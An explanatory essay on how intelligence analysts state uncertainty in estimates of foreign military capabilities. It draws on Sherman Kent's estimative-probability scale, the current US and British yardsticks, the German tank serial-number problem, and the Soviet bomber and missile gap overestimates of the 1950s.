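# How Intelligence Estimates of Foreign Military Capabilities State Their Uncertainty

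## What a capability estimate says and how it states doubt

An intelligence estimate is a judgment, based on partial evidence, about something analysts cannot observe directly. Estimates of foreign military capabilities cover what another state's armed forces have, what they can do with it, and what the state could add to it in future. Analysts have made such estimates of German tanks in the Second World War, Soviet bombers and missiles, Iraqi weapons programmes, the Russian army and, most recently, Chinese AI models. Ministers and generals use them when they buy weapons and plan for war. How far they should rely on an estimate depends on how uncertain it is, and usually they have only the analysts' words to judge that by.

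In the United States, the most authoritative product of this kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a written judgment on one question that the intelligence agencies agree on among themselves. Ford (1993), a former acting chairman of the council that produces NIEs, writes in *Estimative Intelligence* that the agencies pool all their evidence, examine it together, judge what is likely to follow, and state any dissenting views. Senior readers often see only the summary at the front, called the key judgments.

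### Three statements about an airfield

Sherman Kent ran the Office of National Estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for about fifteen years. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, written for a classified CIA journal in 1964, he imagined an officer reporting on a reconnaissance flight over a country he called the Blanks. The officer points to the map and makes three statements.

He first says that there is a new airfield at this spot and that its longest runway measures 10,000 feet. The crew knew where the aircraft was and the camera recorded what lay below, so this is as near to fact as intelligence gets. Next, he says it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. Nobody has seen a document saying so, but the only aircraft on the field are military and the support area looks like those of known military bases. Kent put the strength of that case at about 90 percent. Finally,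 he says that the terrain would let the Blanks lengthen the runways and make the field part of their system of strategic staging bases, and that they probably will sooner or later.

Better evidence, such as a report from a well-placed spy, could settle whether the airfield is military, but it might not settle whether the Blanks will lengthen the runways, because they may not have decided yet. Kent thought that the most important passages of intelligence writing consist mostly of judgments like the officer's second and third, because a state guards most closely what others most want to know about it.

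The officer's last remark also runs two claims together. That the Blanks *could* lengthen the runway follows from the lie of the land. That they *will* is a guess about a government. Disputes over foreign forces keep tripping on this sort of join, and it helps to pull four questions apart:

- What exists? There is a runway, and it is 10,000 feet long.
- How well does it work? The officer was silent on whether the surface can bear a loaded bomber, or whether the Blanks have crews trained to fly from it.
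- What could they build? Flat ground, concrete and labour set the limit here. For weapons this is production capacity: how much a state could make in a given time if it chose to.
- What have they decided? This is intention, which covers firm decisions and mere inclinations alike.

A photograph can answer the first question but give almost no help with the last. An analyst who has good evidence on one of the four questions will be somewhat tempted to use it in place of evidence on the other three.

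### Capability and intention

The CIA took the word "capability" from the armed forces. In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, an early CIA essay, Abbot Smith adopted the military doctrine and defined capabilities as "courses of action within the power of a foreign nation or organization" that would affect American security if carried out. He wanted readers to distinguish capabilities from predictions. Predicting what a state *will* do takes divination and luck, he wrote, whereas finding out what it *can* do is closer to a science and can be taught.

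Smith also distinguished gross capability from net capability. A gross capability takes no account of resistance, as in his example that the Chinese Communists could commit and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina. A net capability allows for what the opponent would do in response, as in the judgment that Israel's army of 49,000 could defeat any one of its immediate neighbours. Smith complained that in some estimates nobody could tell which kind the drafters meant. One credited the Soviet army with the capability of "overrunning" continental Europe, which could mean against everything the West could put in the way, or only that the Soviets had enough men and lorries to spread across the continent if nobody stopped them. The agencies avoided net judgments about Soviet forces because these required knowledge of American war plans, which intelligence officers did not have, and the military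 objected to their guessing. As a result, Smith noted, no national estimate stated the actual military balance in Europe. A count of tanks or missiles is also a gross capability, since it does not show how well they would perform against an enemy.

There is a respectable argument for estimating only what an enemy can do. Strict military teaching held that an intelligence officer must list every significant enemy capability, however unlikely its use, because omissions had led to disasters. Smith answered that a national estimate written this way would never end, since it would have to include possibilities such as Britain conquering Iceland. Analysts have to leave out actions a state has no motive to take, but he advised them to reject these as improbable, never as impossible, because few people had thought Tito capable of turning against Stalin until he did. Policymakers should then see the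 two to six courses of action that remain, with the reasons for thinking each more or less likely.

The Korean War showed the danger of leaving intention out of an estimate altogether. In a memorandum issued on 19 June 1950 on the North Korean regime's capabilities, the CIA judged that the North could attain limited objectives in a short campaign, up to and including the capture of Seoul. According to Ford, a handful of junior analysts wanted to add a serious warning of possible invasion, but their superiors kept the paper to capabilities. The North invaded within the week. The memorandum was roughly right about what the North could do at the outset, but it gave readers no reason to expect an invasion. The present system of national estimates dates from that autumn.

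### "A serious possibility"

Readers soon misunderstood the wording of estimates under the new system too. In March 1951 the agencies issued NIE 29-51, an estimate of the chance that the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, perhaps the estimate's most important reader, asked Kent what odds he and his colleagues had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

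Kent then asked each member of the Board of National Estimates, the senior panel that had approved the wording, the same question. Their answers were scattered between odds of about 20 to 80 and 80 to 20. This shook him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The members had argued over the text and settled on a sentence, believing that they agreed. It was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and he wondered whether they had really agreed on any of the earlier ones.

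With a Board colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, Kent set out to tie words to odds. Their first attempt began with eleven phrases and looked for a number to fit each, which produced distinctions much finer than the evidence could bear. The second began with the numbers and had five steps between certainty and impossibility:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6% |
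| Probable | 75% | 12% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5% |

The table has no row for "possible". Kent wanted to reserve the word for matters that are neither certain nor impossible and for which analysts have no basis for giving odds. He forbade adjectives in front of it, because a phrase like "serious possibility" implies a probability but lets the writer deny having given one. He accepted "could" as a synonym, but noticed that it can also describe a capability without giving any odds, as in "the Soviets could develop such a radar". The grammar is the same in both uses, so a reader can mistake a statement about what the Soviets are able to do for a forecast of what they intend to do.

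Kent's table never became official in his time. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought it gave language a bogus precision. He admitted the force of their other argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. A companion survey, David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about most other terms. The military adopted the idea more readily. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) recounts that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, came to print Kent's table on the inside cover of its estimates.

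### The scales in force now

Every US intelligence agency works under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which Congress prompted after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, first issued it in 2007. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out the seven-step scale. Analysts who express a likelihood must use terms from one of the scale's two parallel rows. If they mix the rows, they must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing.

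Britain has its own scale, the Probability Yardstick, which the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) maintains. It appears in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
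| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The American ranges touch, but the British ones leave gaps, so a British analyst who arrives at 22 percent must move the estimate slightly up or down. The British scale has no term for an even chance. Its "realistic possibility" is the kind of phrase Kent tried to ban, although here it has a number attached. Both scales also differ from Kent's. In 1964 he described his airfield, at 90 percent, as "almost certainly" military. On the modern scales, 90 percent is "very likely" (American) or "highly likely" (British),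 and "almost certain" would overstate it.

PHIA gives the usual reason for stating probabilities in words, which is that most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look more exact than it is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) argue in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* that an analyst has to form a rough probability before she can pick the right word from the scale, so she might as well report the probability. I find it hard to see what the words add once the scale is printed beside them, but agencies have long used them.

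Of the 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994 that Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed, only 16 used numerical odds, even counting phrases like "close to even". Another 70 gave a range of outcomes without indicating, even in words, how probable each was.

ODNI's public guide, *IC Analytic Standards*, dates the directive's latest revision to June 2023. The scale for expressing doubt and the rules around it still match ODNI's *Analytic Standards* as signed in January 2015. The amendments since then require agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year, and give more independence and duties to the ombuds, the official who hears complaints about bias or political pressure. The training clause met a need, since the Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG (2023), found that new analysts at several military intelligence centres had gone without such training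 during the pandemic.

### Likelihood and confidence

Directive 203 also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Likelihood is the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen. Confidence, which analysts state as low, moderate or high, is how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgment.

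Friedman and Zeckhauser use a coin toss to distinguish confidence from likelihood. One can be highly confident that a coin has a one-in-two chance of landing heads, since further study of the coin will barely change that estimate. They also quote a 2007 NIE on Iran that defined the confidence levels. High confidence meant high-quality information, moderate confidence meant credible and plausible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence meant evidence too fragmentary for solid inferences.

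The two measures are not fully independent, though. In a paper that ODNI released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University illustrate this with an invented country called Sylvania. They say it makes sense to judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade its neighbour tomorrow, but not to judge with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose analysts put a statement at 95 percent and expect new evidence to shift the figure. If they expected the revised figure to be higher or lower on average, they should change their estimate now. The possible revisions must therefore average 95 percent, which leaves at most a one-in-ten chance that the next one is 50 percent or below. A judgment that starts at 50 percent has no such limit and could end up anywhere.

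NIU's larger complaint is that the directive did not define the levels. Most agencies settled on the same three but disagreed about the criteria for each. All put the quality of sources first, while some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. The British system is more orderly on paper. PHIA has analysts rate the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject, and explain the rating in a sentence or two. Readers may not want a second scale, however. In 1976 the DIA printed a percentage for each judgment and a letter, A to C, for confidence in the sources. Marchio reports that 128 of the 750 readers surveyed replied. Most of them liked the percentages but few liked the letters, which the agency dropped that July.

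### One missile count, stated several ways

Suppose that analysts must say how many missiles the Blanks have. All the figures here are invented.

"The Blanks have 120 missiles" is a point value. A planner can use the number, but he cannot tell how far off it may be, or whether it is the most likely number or the middle of a wide range.

A bare range, such as "The Blanks have between 80 and 200 missiles", has no fixed meaning. If the analysts mean that 80 and 200 are outer limits, a defence built to stop 200 missiles is large enough. If they mean that the true number has an even chance of falling within the range, and is otherwise equally likely to be above or below it, there is a one in four chance that the Blanks have more than 200.

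The statement "There is an 80 percent chance that the Blanks have between 80 and 200 missiles" removes that ambiguity. If a true number outside the range is again equally likely to be above or below it, the chance of more than 200 missiles is one in ten, and the planner can decide whether to pay for protection against it. Such statements can also be checked, at least in bulk. If the same analysts give a hundred such ranges, about eighty should contain the true number.

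Analysts can also describe the evidence behind the range: "We have low confidence in this estimate, because we have photographed three bases out of perhaps ten and assumed that the others are similar." The planner learns that the range could change considerably when pictures of a fourth base arrive, and that it may be worth waiting for them. He could not infer the width of the range from "low confidence" alone. "High confidence that the Blanks have 120 missiles" is worse, because it could mean anything from an exact count to a well-documented guess.

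If the Blanks also have a factory that could make ten missiles a month, they could have 360 missiles in two years, even if they have not yet ordered any more. If analysts see a 25 percent chance that the government has ordered full production and a 75 percent chance that it has ordered nothing, the average outcome is 180 missiles, which occurs in neither case. Two scenarios with their odds are far more useful here than any single figure.

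Kent knew that readers could easily lose the "if" in an estimate. His office once had to draw up tables showing how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The staff printed an instruction in red over the tables never to use them without the accompanying cautions, in case somebody separated the pages. Kent wrote that analysts doing such work were speculating about quantities without knowing whether the other side had decided to produce "so many as one".

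### What counts as an honest estimate

Here, an "honest" estimate is calibrated, sourced, and open about its assumptions and any dissent. The word describes the estimate, not its writers' character, since they may sincerely believe a badly stated figure.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often things happen: of all the events that analysts put at 70 percent, about 70 percent should occur. A single case rarely shows whether estimates are calibrated. Yugoslavia was not invaded in 1951, but Kent's 65 percent estimate of an invasion had left a 35 percent chance that none would come. Counting hits and misses does not measure calibration either, and Friedman and Zeckhauser show that it rewards false certainty. If an analyst believes that a ruler has a 60 percent chance of surviving the year, and she simply predicts survival and scores a point when she is right, she can expect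 0.6 points. If she reports 60 and 40 percent, and scores whatever probability she gave to the actual outcome, she can expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, so she scores better by hiding her doubt. Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful, since a range of zero to ten thousand missiles will nearly always contain the true number but is too wide to help anyone.

The standards on sources and assumptions come almost directly from the official rules. ODNI expects analysts to describe the quality, age and possible bias of their sources, and to allow for deception. When an argument depends on an assumption, they should say so and explain what follows if it is wrong. In the missile example, the assumption is that the seven unphotographed bases resemble the three photographed ones. The British *Common Analytical Standards* (PHIA, 2025) add that a judgment should be open to refutation,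 with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe.

Both governments tell analysts to point out significant disagreements between agencies to the reader. That works only if the people who disagree know that they do. In 1951 nobody on the Board saw a reason to dissent, because the phrase suited both the member who thought an attack unlikely and the member who thought it very probable. If each member had written down a number first, the State Department could have learned that the Board's estimates ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

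## Estimating German tank production from serial numbers, 1940–1943

In August 1942, British and American intelligence agreed that Germany was producing 1,550 tanks a month. German records that came to light after the war put the figure at 342. A small group of American analysts in London had meanwhile come much closer by using the serial numbers on captured equipment.

The group belonged to the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, describe its work and the older methods it competed with. To estimate total output, intelligence officers extrapolated from pre-war German figures using British or American experience, or multiplied the estimated number of German army units by the equipment each was supposed to have. Both methods involved so many unknowns that they needed rigid or unrealistic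 assumptions to produce an answer. For individual factories, officers had agents' reports and prisoners' statements, which were so contradictory that an analyst could find support for any estimate. Analysts therefore chose figures that seemed reasonable to them, and these were very high after the German victories in Poland and France.

### From tyres to tanks

German manufacturers marked their products with some combination of maker's name, date, serial number and mould number, so that the army could trace faulty equipment and order the right spare parts. The British had collected the markings of about 2,000 tyres from aircraft shot down over Britain and supply dumps in North Africa. They used the markings mainly to identify the makers and had no staff to spare for further analysis, so in early 1943 they let the Americans attempt it.

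Each tyre had a serial number and a two-letter code for the month and year, which hid its age from customers. Some codes were easy to break. Dunlop used "Dunlop Arbeit" spelled backwards, one letter for each month. Continental, the largest firm, used an anagram of "Braunschweig" and numbered its tyres in one continuous series. An anagram seemed needlessly obscure for a tyre company, and the letters would also have fitted the normal spelling if each month had its own separate band of serial numbers. The analysts rejected that alternative after collecting more tyres, because the gaps between the monthly bands were no larger than the gaps within them.

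The group estimated monthly output by combining dates with serial numbers. Its estimate for the first quarter of 1943 was 175,500 tyres a month. The average for that year in the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry was 186,100. Other Allied estimates ranged from 900,000 to 1,200,000.

The group gathered about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, mostly from captured documents such as log books and repair depot records. In its first report, it estimated total German production at no more than 14,000 tanks, when the accepted estimate was about 40,000. For 1942 alone, it estimated 3,400 tanks, compared with the accepted figure of about 18,000.

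### The estimator and its upper bound

The textbook version of the problem is simpler than the one analysts faced in London. An enemy numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total, N, and the Allies are equally likely to capture any of them. If they capture four tanks, numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60, the sample size, k, is 4 and the highest serial number, m, is 60.

The highest serial alone is a poor estimate of N, since it can never be too high and will usually be too low. The gaps between the numbers suggest how much to add. There are 18 unseen numbers below 19, then 20 between 19 and 40, one between 40 and 42, and 17 between 42 and 60. That makes 56 unseen numbers in four gaps, or 14 per gap. Nothing distinguishes the stretch above 60 from the other gaps, so the natural guess is that it also holds 14 numbers, which gives 74 tanks. In general the average gap is (m − k)/k, and the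 estimate is

N = m + (m − k)/k = m(1 + 1/k) − 1.

Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the same formula by counting samples. For the highest number to be m, the other k − 1 numbers must come from the m − 1 below it. The probability of each m is the number of ways to choose those k − 1 numbers divided by the number of ways to choose any k tanks from N. The average highest number, weighted by these probabilities, is k(N + 1)/(k + 1). With 74 tanks and four captures, that is 4 × 75/5, or 60. Replacing the average with the observed m and solving for N gives the formula.

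*A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) credits this estimator to the statistician Leo Goodman, who published it in 1952. It is right on average over many samples, and no other estimator with that property varies less. It still varies a good deal in small samples. With 74 tanks built and four captured, its standard deviation is about 15 tanks.

On its own, then, "74 tanks" has the same defect as "the Blanks have 120 missiles". To find a reasonable upper limit, suppose that there are N tanks. The chance that one captured tank has a number of 60 or less is 60/N, and the chance that all four do is about (60/N)⁴. This chance is 43 percent if N is 74 and 13 percent if N is 100. It falls to 5 percent when N reaches 60 × 0.05^(−1/4), or about 127. For k captured tanks with a highest serial number of m, the bound is m × 0.05^(−1/k), which is at or above the true total in 95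 percent of samples. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (France, 2026), which applies the method to a robot that tracks smells, shows that the rule is exact for continuous readings that can recur. The same tank can't be captured twice, and allowing for that lowers the bound slightly, to 125. Statisticians call this a 95 percent confidence bound, which is different from the low, moderate or high confidence of an intelligence estimate.

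The resulting range, 60 to 127, is lopsided. It extends 14 tanks below the estimate and 53 above it. A tank numbered 60 proves that there are at least 60 tanks, provided the numbering is unbroken, but no four serials can prove that there are not 200. They only make it unlikely, at under 1 percent. The long side is also the one that matters to a general who fears being outnumbered, and it shortens quickly as captures accumulate:

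| Tanks captured (k) | Estimate, as a multiple of m (less one tank) | 95% upper bound, as a multiple of m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 4.47 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

A commander may prefer to know how likely the enemy is to have more tanks than some number that would change his plans. Simon answers this with Bayesian statistics, which combine the serial numbers with a prior, the probability assigned to each possible total before seeing the sample. In his example, the captured tanks are numbered 3, 14 and 15, and the prior treats every total up to 35 as equally likely. The chance of more than 30 tanks is then 6.6 percent, and a range of 15 to 25 has at least an 80 percent chance of containing the total. If the prior allows totals up to 70, the top of that range rises from 25 to 29, so with three tanks the estimate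 still depends on the prior. After nine more captures, the range narrows to 19 or 20 tanks, and the true number in his simulation was 20.

### The estimates beside the German records

Ruggles and Brodie compare three monthly figures with the Speer ministry's statistics:

| Month | Tanks built, by German records | Serial-number estimate | Conventional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
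| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate was 39 percent too high for June 1940, then 10 percent and 4 percent too low for two later months. The conventional estimates were between four and a half and eight times actual production.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the conventional figures, which come from a joint Anglo-American record of 10 August 1942. The Embassy group started work in 1943 and estimated all three months in retrospect, using material the armies had captured in the meantime. Chassis plates also showed only the year of assembly, and Ruggles and Brodie describe the figures as monthly averages, so a match within 4 percent for one month may be partly luck. But a few months' hindsight hardly explains a fivefold error, and the inflated totals were still accepted when the group's first tank report appeared.

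A personal blog post, Stratigery's *Economic Intelligence*, also raises the possibility that decrypted German messages helped with some of the figures, but it offers no evidence that they did. A paper from 1947 could not have said whether they had, because the Allies' breaking of the German Enigma cipher remained secret until 1974.

### Gaps in the numbering

The formula estimates the highest serial number, which equals the number of tanks only if the factories used every number, but they skipped some numbers on tank chassis. Each type of tank had its own series, with Mark I tanks numbered up to 20,000 and Mark II tanks from 20,000 to 30,000, and each manufacturer received bands of numbers within a series.

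It is fairly easy to allow for an unknown starting serial number. Clark and colleagues replace the highest serial number with the spread, s, between the lowest and the highest, and the estimate becomes s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1. For the four tanks above, the spread is 41 and the estimate is 67.

Gaps inside a series cause larger errors. Different models of a tank never shared a block of 100 numbers, so when a factory changed the design, which happened often, it left the rest of the current block unused. If factories used only 60 numbers in each 100, the formula would overstate production by two-thirds. Capturing more tanks would not correct this, because the upper bound would converge on the inflated total.

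The analysts detected gaps in the serial numbers from the last two digits. If the factories had filled every block, about a quarter of the sample should have fallen in each quarter of a block. For the Mark II, the shares from the lowest quarter to the highest were 42, 33, 15 and 10 percent. A rough correction is to assume that the lowest quarter was always full. Full blocks would then have yielded 168 captured numbers for every 100 seen, so the factories would have used about 60 percent of the numbers. The analysts checked the corrected totals separately against engine serials.

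Gearboxes were even more useful because each type of tank used gearboxes from one or two unbroken series of serial numbers. A few tanks were therefore enough to estimate production, once the analysts had allowed for replacement gearboxes. By January 1945 they knew how many Mark V (Panther) tanks Germany had built in November.

### Two Panthers and their wheels

Shortly before D-Day, army intelligence heard rumours of large-scale Panther production. The analysts had only two Panthers to examine, one from Sicily and one that the Russians had captured. Each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre showed the number of its mould. All the tyres on the second tank came from one plant. Every mould number from 1 to 9 appeared at least three times and no higher number appeared, so the plant evidently had nine moulds.

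The tyres on the tank from Sicily came from three firms. The analysts had about 20 tyres from one of these firms. The highest mould number was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about 3, so they estimated that the firm had 80 moulds. Ruggles and Brodie print no general formula, but the estimate is close to 77 × (1 + 1/20) − 1 = 79.85.

In a footnote, they also put the odds at 13 out of 14 that the estimate was less than 10 percent too low. The upper-bound method gives the same odds. If the plant had 88 moulds, the chance that 20 tyres would all show 77 or less would be (77/88)²⁰, or about one in fourteen. In the same footnote, they state the assumption behind the odds, that the plant was using its moulds to capacity and so at about the same rate.

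British wheel makers then advised on how many tyres such moulds could produce. After setting aside some tyres as replacements, the analysts estimated production of 270 Panthers a month by February 1944. A second calculation, from the ratio of moulds to output for other German tanks, gave a similar result. The actual figure was 276. The estimate relied on so many assumptions that the close match was partly luck, but it gave the Western Allies reason to expect far more Panthers than they had planned for.

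### Skewed samples and false markings

Captured equipment is rarely a random sample. Aircraft tyres made up almost 60 percent of the first collection of tyres but only about 15 percent of German tyre production, because so many came from aircraft shot down over Britain. The analysts therefore treated aircraft and lorry tyres separately. They then checked that each big manufacturer's share of the sample matched its share of estimated production, and that a random subset of a month's tyres gave nearly the same production estimate as the full set.

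*The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) treats the wartime results as a sign that the estimator tolerates modest departures from random sampling. The estimator may tolerate them, but the tank figures are weak evidence of this because the analysts had corrected for unused serial numbers before estimating the total.

The estimates for assault guns, which were guns mounted on tank chassis, were 71 percent too low for 1942 and 62 percent too low for 1943 because nobody had collected the right markings. The field teams preferred tanks, so the group had no serial numbers for many types of assault gun. The analysts knew that these estimates were doubtful. Their own study of gun markings contradicted the estimates and later proved right, but the analysts did not adopt its results.

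Deception would have been harder to correct. After 1940 the Germans replaced the tank makers' names with three-letter codes, but they did so carelessly. Krupp's Magdeburg works filed its name off the old plates and stamped the code "bqo" in its place, and army inspectors elsewhere kept using their old personal stamps. The serial numbers remained sequential. If the factories had skipped numbers at random, the estimates would have been too high, but the Germans would also have had to disguise engines, gearboxes and wheels to keep the analysts from noticing. Simon suggests that a manufacturer could obscure its serials and still trace its own parts.

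### What serial numbers leave out

Estimates based on the serial numbers of components can overstate the number of finished weapons. The group used numbers on V-1 flying bomb parts to estimate that Germany had built 18,000 of the bombs in June and July 1944. The true figure was probably no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal held up final assembly while factories kept making parts. The analysts saw that 18,000 bombs did not fit the rate of launches, but they could not explain why during the war. Estimates of a country's stock of AI chips that rely on production totals can go wrong in the same way.

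Their first estimate for the V-2 rocket was too low, at 670 against an actual 1,900, because the Germans had numbered the early test rockets in a separate series. They had called 670 a minimum, which was correct but did not indicate how much higher the total might be. Later V-2 estimates were off by no more than 17 percent.

A production total also doesn't show how good the weapons are. In a thesis on the Anglo-American response to the heavy Tiger tank, East (2020) judges it superior to any British or American tank in the second half of the war, but a production total counts a Tiger the same as a far weaker tank. To judge quality, the Allies still depended on older kinds of evidence, which again proved unreliable. From about 1938 the British press reported German tanks of 70 to 90 tons, and according to The Tank Museum's *When did British Intelligence learn about The Tiger?*, those weights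 stayed in British intelligence reports through 1942.

Serial numbers also record only past production. The wheel moulds came closest to showing production capacity, since they indicated how many wheels the plants could make, but the figure of 270 Panthers a month assumed that the assembly plants were keeping pace. The wheels of a tank already captured in Sicily also could not have shown whether Berlin had since decided to double the programme or cancel it.

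## How Soviet bombers and missiles were overestimated, 1955–1961

American analysts in the 1950s had no captured Soviet bombers or missiles to take serial numbers from, and for most of the decade they had no agents inside the missile programme. They based their estimates on what Soviet factories could produce and, later, on what Soviet leaders might want. Both methods greatly overestimated how many long-range weapons the Soviet Union had.

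Analysts overestimated bombers first, after Western observers at a 1955 Soviet air display saw more heavy jet bombers than they had expected. The analysts took this as a sign of mass production, multiplied the floor space of the likely factories by an assumed rate of output, and forecast a fleet of several hundred. They had estimated production capacity, most of which the Soviet Union did not use. By February 1960, the agencies expected only 135 heavy bombers that summer and a peak of 150 a year later, according to CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960).

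The end of this "bomber gap" did not make analysts more cautious about missiles. A 1968 paper by the CIA officer Howard Stoertz, filed in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), lists the cut in bomber production among the things that misled them, because they presumed that the Soviet Union had given up bombers to spend more on missiles.

### What Moscow could build

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (1957) dates the first two flights to 21 August and 7 September. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October.

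CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate the agencies issued on 10 December as SNIE 11-10-57, judged that the missile program had an extremely high priority in Moscow, "if indeed it is not presently on a 'crash' basis". It defined a first operational capability as ten prototype missiles with trained units at completed launch sites, and a substantial capability as 500 missiles, but called both definitions arbitrary. CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing dated the next day, records that the agencies had changed their estimated date for the first capability from 1960–1961 to some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959. According to Stoertz, they also indicated that the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles in service between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The direct evidence was a few test flights and two satellites.

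In 1958 US intelligence agencies slowed their timetable slightly. NIE 11-5-58, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, projected that the Soviet Union would have its first ten long-range missiles in 1959. The agencies judged that it had the technical and industrial capability to field 100 about a year after the first ten, and 500 in 1961 or at the latest in 1962. They knew of four to six long-range test firings and had no direct evidence of preparations for production or deployment. In a footnote, they warned that they had chosen 100 and 500 arbitrarily, to give some measure of Soviet capacity, and that the numbers did not represent probable requirements or stockpiles.

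The figure of 500 missiles in the 1957 and 1958 estimates was the number Moscow could build if it tried, as the footnote made clear. But the same paragraph began with the agencies' belief that Soviet planners intended to have a "sizeable" force at the earliest practicable date, so a reader who skipped the footnote would naturally have taken 500 as the intended size. In 1959 Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviets "could have" a three-to-one superiority in missiles in the near future. His "could" was ambiguous in the way Kent later described.

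### From possible to probable

In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal history by the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter, recounts that an agency paper accepted the claim as fact in June.

American sensors could detect most launches from the Soviet test range, and a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had been counting them. In November 1958 the panel knew of ten tests and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When it met again in late August 1959, it knew of only 15 more. It concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace, which contradicted the talk of a crash programme. The panel still thought that Moscow would deploy 400 to 500 missiles, perhaps by late 1962.

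NIE 11-8-59, which the agencies approved on 9 February 1960, adopted the panel's view of the pace. It was their first attempt to estimate how many ICBMs Moscow probably would have. It also switched from counting missiles in stock to counting missiles on launchers, because a missile without a launcher cannot be fired. It projected 35 for mid-1960, 140–200 for mid-1961, 250–350 for mid-1962 and 350–450 for mid-1963.

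Nobody in Washington had a document showing what Soviet leaders had decided, so the agencies tried to work out what a Soviet planner would want. They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would give Moscow a very high assurance of severely damaging the bomber bases of the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) and unprotected American missile sites. Even then, the Soviet Union would have to expect retaliation from bombers already in the air, submarines, carriers and protected missile sites. In CIA's text, the agencies reasoned that Soviet leaders would not pay for a crash programme that fell short of decisive superiority, and they saw no indication that one was under way. They therefore projected a smaller force, large enough for "a substantial deterrent and pre-emptive attack capability".

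That phrase does not give a number by itself. According to Parkinson and Potter, the drafters based the low end of the range on the output of one missile factory and the high end on the output of two. The agencies had said they were estimating Soviet intentions, but they still calculated much of the estimate from production capacity.

The range of 140 to 200 missiles for mid-1961 also came without odds. All the agencies thought more than 200 "unlikely", a kind of judgment that most estimates of the period left out, but none said how likely the true number was to fall below 140. The Army and Navy chose 140, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force leaned towards 200. The Air Force disagreed with the others about later years because it believed that Moscow did want decisive superiority, and it forecast 640 missiles on launchers in mid-1963.

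In January 1960 the new Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, testified to Congress that there was no missile gap, and explained that intelligence estimates were now based on what the Soviets intended to do rather than on what they could do. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson, opening a hearing with the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, asked why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles answered that the agencies were relying on more evidence about the Soviet programme as well as a new yardstick.

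He had a point, because the slow pace of testing was real evidence. But the estimate fell from 500 missiles to 140–200 partly because the agencies knew more about the Soviet programme and partly because they had changed the definition of the number. A senator comparing the figures could not tell how much of the drop came from each change. To a suspicious senator, the government seemed to have closed the missile gap by redefining it. If the agencies had published figures under both definitions in 1958 and again in 1960, Congress could have seen how far each had moved.

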